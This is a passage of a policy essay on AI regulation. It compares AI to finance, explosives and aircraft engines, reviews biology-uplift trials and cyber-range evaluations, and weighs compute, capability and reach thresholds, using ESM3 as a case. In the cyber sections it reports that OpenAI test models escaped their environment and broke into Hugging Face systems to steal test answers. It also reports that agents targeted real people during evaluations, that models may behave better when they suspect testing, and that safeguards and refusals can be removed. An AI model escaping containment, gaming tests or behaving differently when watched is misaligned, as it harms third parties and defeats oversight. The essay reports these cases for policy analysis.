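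But the "activities" in FSOC's guidance also differ from applications of AI. The council looks for practices that many firms share and that could hurt the whole economy, such as relying on money that lenders can withdraw overnight. An AI regulator taking the same approach would look for patterns such as hundreds of hospitals using one model for both their main and backup systems, which it could miss if it checked each hospital's software separately.

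American proposals on AI have also used finance as a direct model. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a counterpart to FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Every company maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join, and the supervising agency could add companies that had structured themselves to avoid the rules. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

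Thomas cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan of this kind. Bessent also chairs FSOC, where he wants to address risky activities before designating individual firms. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because insurers already have regulators who can act on a risky practice, while no federal agency has comparable power over AI developers. Even FSOC's 2019 guidance allowed the council to designate a firm when existing regulators couldn't address the problem.

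### When the law controls the thing itself

Five features help to explain why lawmakers sometimes control a thing or its maker as well as its use. The answers in the table are rough:

| | Severe harm from one misuse or failure | Few harmless uses | Few makers | Failure spreads | Hard to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | Rarely | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Explosives | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, if stolen |
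| Medicine | Usually to one patient | No | Partly | A hidden flaw affects many patients | Unused stock is recoverable |
| Aircraft engine | Yes | No | Yes | A design flaw affects many aircraft | Regulators can ground aircraft |
| Large bank | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | A bank run is hard to stop |

Regulators certify aircraft engines even though nearly every flight is harmless, so having many harmless uses evidently doesn't exempt a product from regulation. The people who depend on medicines and engines also cannot check these products themselves, and downstream firms have much the same problem with a model whose training they never saw.

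Which technologies AI models resemble depends on the risk. One successful attempt to make a contagious pathogen could kill a great many people, so a model that gave real help in making one would resemble explosives. An unfair hiring tool, by contrast, does its damage through thousands of separate decisions. How much models actually help with the worst harms is a disputed empirical question.

Ng is clearly right that a model as a whole has many harmless uses. But some abilities, such as making a virus spread more easily, have few legitimate users. That favours controlling particular abilities over licensing the whole model, much as the law on ammonium nitrate restricts high concentrations without banning fertiliser.

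The number of makers depends on the stage of the supply chain. There are about as few frontier developers as makers of large aircraft engines. But once a model's weights are public, anyone can copy and retrain it, whereas a person with the complete plans for a jet engine still cannot build one at home.

Banking is a good analogy for failures that spread through shared models or shared mistakes, although the harm may spread more slowly than in a bank run and go no further than bad decisions. The analogy fits weapons misuse poorly, because one person's misuse of a model doesn't cause the next person's.

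How easily a model can be recalled depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. A developer that keeps them private can switch the model off faster than a regulator could ground a fleet of aircraft. Once the weights are published, the model is harder to recall than explosives and, unlike them, can be used repeatedly.

No common AI risk has all five features. Help with weapons scores high on severity and, for open models, on difficulty of recall. Unfair hiring scores high only on spread. An AI agent that attacks other people's computers could score high on severity and spread, and if it copied itself elsewhere, it would be hard to recall even if its model were closed. A legislator who used a single analogy for all of these risks would choose the wrong rule for some of them.

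### What an analogy can prove

An analogy can disprove a general claim about the law. Engine certification shows that regulators can reasonably test a component before knowing every product it will go into, so "regulate applications, not technology" isn't a general principle of safety law. Motors and pencils show that a technology doesn't need a licence just because some of its uses are dangerous.

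Analogies can also warn lawmakers about practical problems. When MetLife challenged its designation, FSOC had to argue in court over whether it must consider the likelihood of harm, whether it must count the costs of designation, and who had to prove what. Lawmakers who let a regulator designate AI models should settle these questions in advance.

An analogy cannot show whether a model is like a motor or like an explosive, because that is what the two sides disagree about. Ng's comparison assumes that the danger comes from what people build around the model, while Marcus's assumes that the model itself may be dangerous enough to need controls. Each comparison persuades mainly people who already accept its assumption. Models also do things that none of these products do. Some can gain new abilities from software that other people write after the release, and some have attacked computers that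 nobody asked them to attack. Finding out how often such things cause serious harm, and who could have prevented it, requires studying cases involving AI.

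## Whether serious harm arises in the model or in its use

Any harm from AI requires both a model and someone who runs it, so the dispute is about which matters more. If the danger comes mainly from the model, tests of its abilities should predict harm in many settings, and replacing a weak model with a strong one should make a safe situation dangerous. If the danger comes mainly from the use, the same model should be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, and its test scores should predict little unless we also know who is using it and what it has access to.

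The best experiment would change either the model or its use and keep the other fixed. Evaluators often give several models the same task, but they much less often test one model in several settings, because this requires laboratories, volunteers or well-defended computer networks. There are also no real cases of the worst harms to count. Nobody is publicly known to have killed people with a biological weapon made with a model's help, so the evidence comes from trials with safer materials and from written tests.

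### Biology: novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. If such scores predict harm, access to o3 should make a beginner much better at laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with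 the safety filters off. Before the assignment, everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no training in the laboratory work.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, though chance could explain that gap. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

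So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results can't rule out a moderate effect, but they are evidence against a very large one. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that finding information is the easy part of making a weapon. The trial even left out one of the hard parts, obtaining equipment and materials, because the laboratory supplied them.

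*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, which involved joining pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original study counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent.

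Part of the failure therefore came from bad advice, which is a fault in the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. The researchers can't tell how many of the other participants would have failed later for a different reason.

AI already helped a lot in 2025 with tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, some with a 13-hour limit. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best results from them. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked,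 concluded that "model capability alone does not determine risk".

In 2025, similar models helped novices a great deal with desk work but at most modestly with laboratory work, much as people who locate the harm in a model's use would predict. But this gap may not last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites work showing that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Machines can also replace some of the manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully.

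The models in the laboratory trial are now old. Participants mostly used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. No laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have tested the newer models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two other laboratory trials, but they had only 8 and 10 participants, far too few to be conclusive.

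Developers still release models on weaker evidence than this. Before launching its Beam model, Reflection compared it with Kimi K3, an existing model, by having novices write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody checked whether the plans would work in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials, meant for more capable models, are at an early stage.

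Both large studies also gave AI only to novices. A trained biologist already has the manual skills that held the novices back and is more likely to notice bad advice. The difficulty of laboratory work therefore protects least against the people closest to being able to do harm.

The trials don't show that today's models could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, or that the difficulty of laboratory work will always prevent it. A model's abilities seem increasingly important to the risk of biological weapons, but written tests measure that risk poorly. To learn how much a new model helps, a regulator would have to watch people use it in a laboratory, including people with some training.

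### Cyberattacks: same network, different model

A model that can run commands can carry out a cyberattack itself, without a laboratory, so one would expect its abilities to matter more for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with simulated company networks. One of them, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and that the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, managed 16 steps on average. Later tests produced these results:

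| Simulated network | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

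Zero Energy is the hardest of these networks. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in. All three OpenAI models faced the same network, so the difference between complete failure and complete success came from the models. This is the clearest support for the view that danger can come from the model itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

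Models also differ sharply on other tests. ExploitGym, a benchmark by university researchers, measures whether models can turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, while every other model tested succeeded on fewer than 15. Newer models aren't always better, since Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on fewer than Opus 4.6.

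Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests. The table partly supports them, since the gap between six and three successes in ten attempts could easily be due to chance. But this shows only that Mythos Preview wasn't unique, which is little reassurance if both models are dangerous.

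A better objection is that the tests used a simulated network. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with the OpenAI models. A criminal using the public version would face those safeguards, and the target company might notice the attack, so the tests don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

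Safeguards outside the model support the view that serious harm arises in use, because they can make the same model much less useful to a criminal. But they last only while the developer controls access. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Refusals barely hindered the evaluators, and anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals.

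Open models can also be cheap to use. A long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that got about as far. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. AISI doesn't know whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

Testing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks gives useful warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Whether they do serious damage still depends on how well hospitals, companies and governments protect their networks. Rules for models can give those defenders some extra months to prepare.

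### What a test of one model can miss

Test results depend partly on how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) the model may use. On its shorter cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within that limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. On the simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that models would probably still improve with more.

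The software around a model also affects what it can do. AISI tests models with a simple set of tools so that it can compare them over time, but this understates what they can do with better tools. A regulator who tests a model with few tools and little time could therefore call it safe, and a customer with a larger budget could then show that it is not, without changing the model's parameters.

This supports each side a little. Whoever uses a model chooses its tools and running time, so its ability isn't fixed when training ends. But more running time probably wouldn't have let most of the weaker models in ExploitGym match Mythos Preview, and nobody has shown that it would. A sensible test would give the model the tools and running time that a serious attacker could obtain.

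Results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would grow from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half within a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The exact pace is uncertain because the estimate rests on few very long tasks and few models, but testing once a year would clearly be too infrequent. Abilities can also change noticeably between versions of a model with the same name, as the two versions of Mythos Preview in the table show.

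Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects this, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

### Before release: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped the environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Willison explains that they did this to steal the answers to the test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's working systems.

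Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried it out. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model used only internally, and says GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says the protections it uses for customers would have detected the intrusion.

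Supporters of regulating use can fairly point out that OpenAI chose to run these models on hacking tasks with fewer safeguards. The same models might have done nothing wrong in a different setting. But no customer had deployed the research model, and a list of sensitive applications wouldn't normally include a developer's own tests. The harm also depended on the models' ability, because a much weaker model couldn't have got out. This case is therefore better evidence that some danger arises before release than arguments about hypothetical future models.

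The episode supports developer-based regulation at least as well. The technical report describes warning signs, including agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in OpenAI's internal systems in early July. The important question was whether the company noticed, understood and acted on these signs before the next test, and no examination of the finished model would answer it. The remedies OpenAI promised, such as better isolation, closer monitoring and a stronger process for responding to incidents, also mostly concern how the company runs its research.

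Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that agents running on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI targeted real people and organisations during AISI's tests. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can evidently be dangerous itself, so a law that requires such tests should also require testers, including governments, to contain the model properly.

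Existing laws are poorly suited to the Hugging Face intrusion. The AI Act's research exception could exclude the internal model that did much of the damage, though not a model already on the EU market. An intrusion that kills nobody and disrupts no critical infrastructure may also not count as a serious incident under the Act. The intrusion fell far short of the deaths or damage that the American state laws require for a catastrophic risk, but a regulator would want to hear about such a near miss.

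Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Those powers, including the right to demand documents and access to models, took effect only on 2 August, about two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure.

### Discrimination, error and fraud

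Everyday harms from AI, unlike harms from AI-assisted biological weapons, have already occurred many times. Many involved models far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model to exceed that threshold, so practically every earlier case involved a model below it.

| Case | What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
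|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2010s | A scoring model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud | The tax authority |
| Detroit, 2020 | Police arrested Robert Williams after facial-recognition software matched him to a shoplifter | The police, or the software's maker |
| Air Canada, 2022 | A chatbot gave a grieving customer false information about a discount | The airline |
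| New York, March 2023 | Lawyers filed a brief with court rulings that ChatGPT had invented | The lawyers, or OpenAI |

In all four cases, someone using the model's output could have prevented the harm by checking it. The lawyers could have looked up the rulings in minutes. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, the police agreed not to arrest people based on a facial-recognition match alone, a rule that would help however accurate the software is.

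The quality of the model still matters. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many facial-recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others, while some showed hardly any difference. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it makes sense to study models for some harms. Normal Tech gives the example of an investigation in which most of the language models tested often answered questions about an election wrongly. So a flaw can lie in the model and still be unrelated to the advanced abilities that the EU's tier is about.

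Cloning a face or a voice for fraud doesn't take one of the largest language models, and neither did making the sexual images in the Grok case. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. Banks can do more against this kind of fraud by delaying large unusual payments than a developer can by testing a chatbot. But a model's abilities could increase fraud considerably if an agent could find victims and talk to thousands of them at once.

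These cases can't establish what share of recorded harm comes from models outside the tier. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, which rarely identify the exact model, let alone its training compute. The collections also miss many harms. Job applicants rejected by a hiring tool rarely learn why, so discrimination is probably much more common than the records show.

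Even a complete count of harms by model could mislead, because it would partly reflect how much each model is used. Suppose an advanced model handles a billion conversations and gives harmful advice in 1 percent of them, while a small model handles 10 million and does so in 5 percent. The advanced model would account for about 95 percent of the harmful advice, even though it is five times safer per conversation. Popular chatbots now run on models trained with well over 10²⁵ operations, so a growing share of everyday mistakes will come from models in the systemic-risk tier because more people use them.

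A regulator can better decide where to act by asking what would have prevented each harm. Discrimination and ordinary errors can usually be prevented if the employer, hospital or public body relying on the output checks it, and the developer is required to test for known flaws and disclose them. Neither measure has to depend on how advanced the model is.

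## Whether compute, capability or reach can identify the models that matter

How advanced a model is matters much more for the risk of cyberattacks and weapons than for the risk of unfair hiring. A law that puts extra duties on models that pose cyberattack or weapons risks needs a rule for identifying them. Lawmakers have mainly considered rules based on how much computation went into training a model, what it can do in tests, and how many people or businesses depend on it.

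### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations for each.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

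6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, lists the same figure. That amount of compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold and would take the ten thousand chips in the earlier example about 110 days.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is divided into sections and uses only about 37 billion parameters for any one token. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

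6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a third of the EU's threshold, or less than ten days on the same chips. Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place V3 well above the threshold.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason at length before answering. On a set of American school competition problems, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8 percent for R1, 39.2 percent for V3 and 23.3 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. R1 would have crossed the EU's threshold only if its extra training had used twice as much computation as V3's training, and it almost certainly used far less. The Act therefore presumes that Llama is among the most advanced models but does not presume this of R1, which reasons much better.

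All three models are old as of December 2026, and the largest training runs are now far above the threshold. But the comparison still shows that a model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more.

### How many models are above the threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from twelve companies that were trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and it could not rule out another 22. The number is certainly higher now, but there seems to be no newer public count. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

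The leading models also far exceed the threshold. Our World in Data, using Epoch's figures, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 94 times the threshold.

Outsiders can estimate training compute only roughly because many developers don't publish the number of parameters or tokens. In those cases, Epoch AI often estimates compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

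A regulator can demand a developer's records, but journalists, researchers and rival companies usually can't check whether the developer should have notified the Commission.

### The case for compute

Training compute is the only one of the three measures that a developer can know before the model exists. Meta could have calculated Llama's training compute once it had chosen the number of parameters and tokens. This matters most for dangers that arise before release, which tests can't reveal until there is a model to test and customer counts can't reveal at all.

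A compute figure is also fairly easy to check. A regulator can compare it with the number of chips the company used and how long they ran, and ask the company to explain any large discrepancy.

The threshold also exempts most small firms. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and cites comments from Anthropic suggesting that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A company that adapts someone else's model for dentists will spend far less.

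More compute tends to produce more capable models. Epoch AI could estimate compute from test scores only because the two are related. Defenders of the threshold need only this rough connection, because the Act lets a provider argue that its model is an exception and lets the Commission add models that fall below the threshold.

### Where compute misleads

Google made the main objections to compute thresholds before the Act was final, in its 2023 paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It argued that compute predicts performance only if the model's architecture, training method and data stay the same, and developers keep changing all three. It also described two hypothetical models that a compute threshold would treat alike because they were trained with equal compute, although only one had carefully checked data and continuous safety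 testing.

Later models have strengthened the first of these points. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had learned from more data than any model before it, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

A reasoning model does much of its computation after training. If R1 writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it uses about forty times as much computation as it would if it answered immediately, and none of this counts towards its training compute. In the threshold's defence, extra reasoning helps only a model that has learned to use it, and large models can reason at length too. But training compute still doesn't put the models in the right order. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning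 models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably all below the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations.

R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Early reasoning models gained a lot of ability from relatively little of this training. The threshold should work better as developers use more compute for it, because the Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before its release. The R1 problem could therefore become less common among the leading companies, though a smaller firm could still copy their methods with little compute.

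Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 200 billion tokens of worked answers, and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens that include them. Writing the answers takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, and training the small model takes about 10²³. The total is roughly a fortieth of the EU's threshold, although the small model has acquired some of the large one's skill. If the law also counted the large model's original training, the small model would exceed the threshold, but so would every weak mobile phone model trained on the same answers.

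In that example, the model's written answers are synthetic data. Under Recital 111, the compute used to generate such data counts toward the training total, so a developer can't lower that total by moving most of its computation into a separate data-generation stage. But a developer that downloads answers from the internet may not know which model wrote them or how much compute that took.

Even honest developers can reach different totals for the compute used to train a model. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in one step. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch counts this as two operations, but some sources count it as one. A model that took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual method would take 7.5 × 10²⁴ by the other and fall below the threshold. Epoch also doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on short, rough numbers counts the same as one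 on long, exact numbers. The recital doesn't specify whether to count trial models that the developer abandons, or thousands of failed attempts during reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines answer some of these questions, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Disputes over counting matter only for models near the threshold, since a model at 94 times the threshold is above it by any method. The other objections are more serious because they concern models that are very capable despite being well below it.

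### Capability thresholds

Google wanted to replace compute with performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. Crash tests measure how a car performs rather than the resources used to build it. A capability threshold could have covered R1 because of its reasoning ability and excluded a large but mediocre model.

A capability threshold can be tied more closely to the danger of cyberattacks than any compute threshold. For example, a law could cover any model that completes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models' hacking skills. In April 2026, this would have covered Claude Mythos Preview but not Claude Opus 4.6.

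But the legislator would have to decide how often the model must succeed. A law that required success in most attempts would have left out the April version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three in ten, even though a real attacker can keep trying. The law would also have to specify the tools and running time, since both affect the result.

Biological tests are harder still. Suppose a law covered models that double a novice's odds of completing a set of laboratory tasks. The 2025 laboratory trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably, so a developer could run a trial of the same size on a model above the legal threshold and find no statistically significant effect. Written tests are cheaper, but they leave out the laboratory work.

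Capability results also come late. A developer can sometimes predict a model's overall performance from smaller training runs, but it can't fully test whether the model can break into a network until the model is trained. People may discover important abilities only after release, when they connect the model to better software. A law that relied on tests alone might therefore impose security duties only after someone had stolen the model's parameters.

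The most awkward problem is that if a dangerous result brings burdensome duties, the developer has an incentive to test narrowly, stop early or use poor tools. Google's paper makes this worse by calling compulsory outside testing disproportionate and proposing that voluntary codes define the tests.

A legislator could answer this by requiring thorough tests, having outsiders run them, and presuming that an untested model has the dangerous ability. These are good answers, but the law must still specify who has to test. Requiring testing from every student who trains a small model would be absurd, so a capability threshold will usually need a first filter based on training compute, company size or model type.

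Google also argued that tests have an advantage because they take a model's safeguards into account. This is sensible for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but if the weights are published, users can quickly remove the safeguards that were tested. Google acknowledges in its paper that a less capable model can pose more risk in a dangerous setting, and that the way a developer releases a model may let people remove its safety filters. The regulator would therefore have to test open models with their refusals removed.

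### Reach thresholds

Unlike compute and capability thresholds, a count of users reflects how many people a model's errors can reach. If a model invents a drug interaction once in 10,000 answers, 100 doctors who each ask it ten questions a day will get one invented interaction every ten days. With 100,000 doctors, the same model, with the same parameters and test scores, will produce 100 a day.

This makes reach the natural test for systemic risk in the financial sense. A test based on reach, like the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, would also continue to cover an old model for as long as people relied on it.

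Google objected that harmful capabilities drive risk, and that people with bad intentions will look for a useful model whether or not it is popular. This objection is right about deliberate misuse but weaker for ordinary mistakes, and Google conceded that wider deployment might make harm from known risks more likely.

Counting users is also hard. Suppose a developer has 200 registered business customers, each of which builds the model into software for 1,000 other firms. Although 200,000 firms depend on the model, the developer would fall far short of the 10,000 business users at which the AI Act presumes high reach. It would pass that threshold only if the Commission counted indirect customers, and the developer may not know about them. Download counts don't reliably measure the reach of open models either, since a company can download the same file a thousand times, or download it once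 and serve a million people.

The total number of users also doesn't show what they use the model for. Fifty hospitals that rely on a model to sort emergency patients would worry a regulator more than 20,000 shops that use it to write adverts. Google made a similar point about decision-makers in critical sectors. A better measure would record which services depend on the model, for which tasks, and how quickly they could switch to something else. A regulator could collect this information only after people had started using the model, and much of it would have to come from the users.

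| Measure | Catches | Misses | When a regulator can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Expensive new models, including those nobody outside the company has used | Cheap or specialised models with dangerous abilities | Before or during training |
| Tested capability | Models that show a particular dangerous ability, whatever they cost | Abilities nobody tested for, or that appear only with better tools | After training, and sometimes only after release |
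| Reach | Models that many people depend on, including old and mediocre ones | Dangerous models with few users, and copies that nobody can count | After people have adopted the model |

### ESM3, a model that all three could miss

ESM3 is a 2024 model that designs proteins. A user can supply part of a protein's sequence, its shape or keywords about its function, and the model fills in the rest. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) report using it to design a new fluorescent protein that is only 58 percent identical to the closest known one. They estimate that natural evolution would need more than 500 million years to produce a difference that large.

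The same ability could help someone alter a toxin or a virus. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. The paper calls these judgements subjective and doesn't back them with experiments. It also cites researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much danger.

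ESM3 is unlikely to enter the EU's systemic-risk tier, partly because it doesn't write or understand human language. Only general-purpose models can enter the tier, and the Commission's guidelines treat language as a sign that a model is general-purpose, on the grounds that it gives a model an unusually wide range of abilities. The guidelines also give a model of physical systems as an example of one that is too narrow to qualify. Yet Recital 98 of the AI Act treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences.

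*The Case for ESM3* treats language as the main obstacle. It states that even the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the guidelines' threshold of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. This is a mistake. Hayes, Rao and colleagues give that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. Biohub's *ESM3*, the launch announcement, likewise pairs a figure of more than 10²⁴ operations with 98 billion parameters. In the supplement to the version of the paper that *Science* published, Hayes and Rives (2025) list the compute for each size:

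| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | About 2.7 × 10²¹ | Anyone can download it |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | Through the developer's servers |
| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Through the developer's servers |

Estimating training compute as six times parameters times tokens gives nearly the same results. The open version's training compute is therefore about 1/37 of the threshold for a general-purpose model and about 1/3,700 of the threshold for systemic risk.

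Given this correction, if the Commission dropped its language requirement and changed nothing else, the guidelines would cover only the large version, which has safety filters and which the developer can monitor. The open version is the paper's main concern because anyone can run it at home, but it would still be too small to be covered.

Compute is a fairly good guide to ability within the ESM3 family. Hayes and Rives gave the models a hard design task, building a protein around atoms in specified positions. After extra tuning, the small version solved 19 percent of the problems, the medium 37 percent and the large 66 percent. But RFdiffusion, a protein-design tool that works differently, solved 48 percent. A threshold based on ESM3's compute might be useless for the next kind of biological model.

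The developers also ran something close to Google's imagined experiment, comparing two versions of the model trained with the same compute. They removed data on viruses from the open version's training data and left the other version's unfiltered. They measured how well each version's predictions about mutations in viral proteins correlated with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Filtering lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.17, about as good as a simple method that uses no information about the particular protein family. On other proteins the score barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. Measuring compute could not have revealed the difference in performance on viral proteins, the ability that matters most here.

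This makes the open version a weaker example of danger than it first appears. Even without filtering, the model predicted viral mutations less accurately than EVMutation, an older statistical method, so its marginal risk on that task was probably small. Someone might restore part of the missing ability by training the open version on viral data. The best reason to fix the gap is that a much more dangerous successor could escape the Act for the same reasons.

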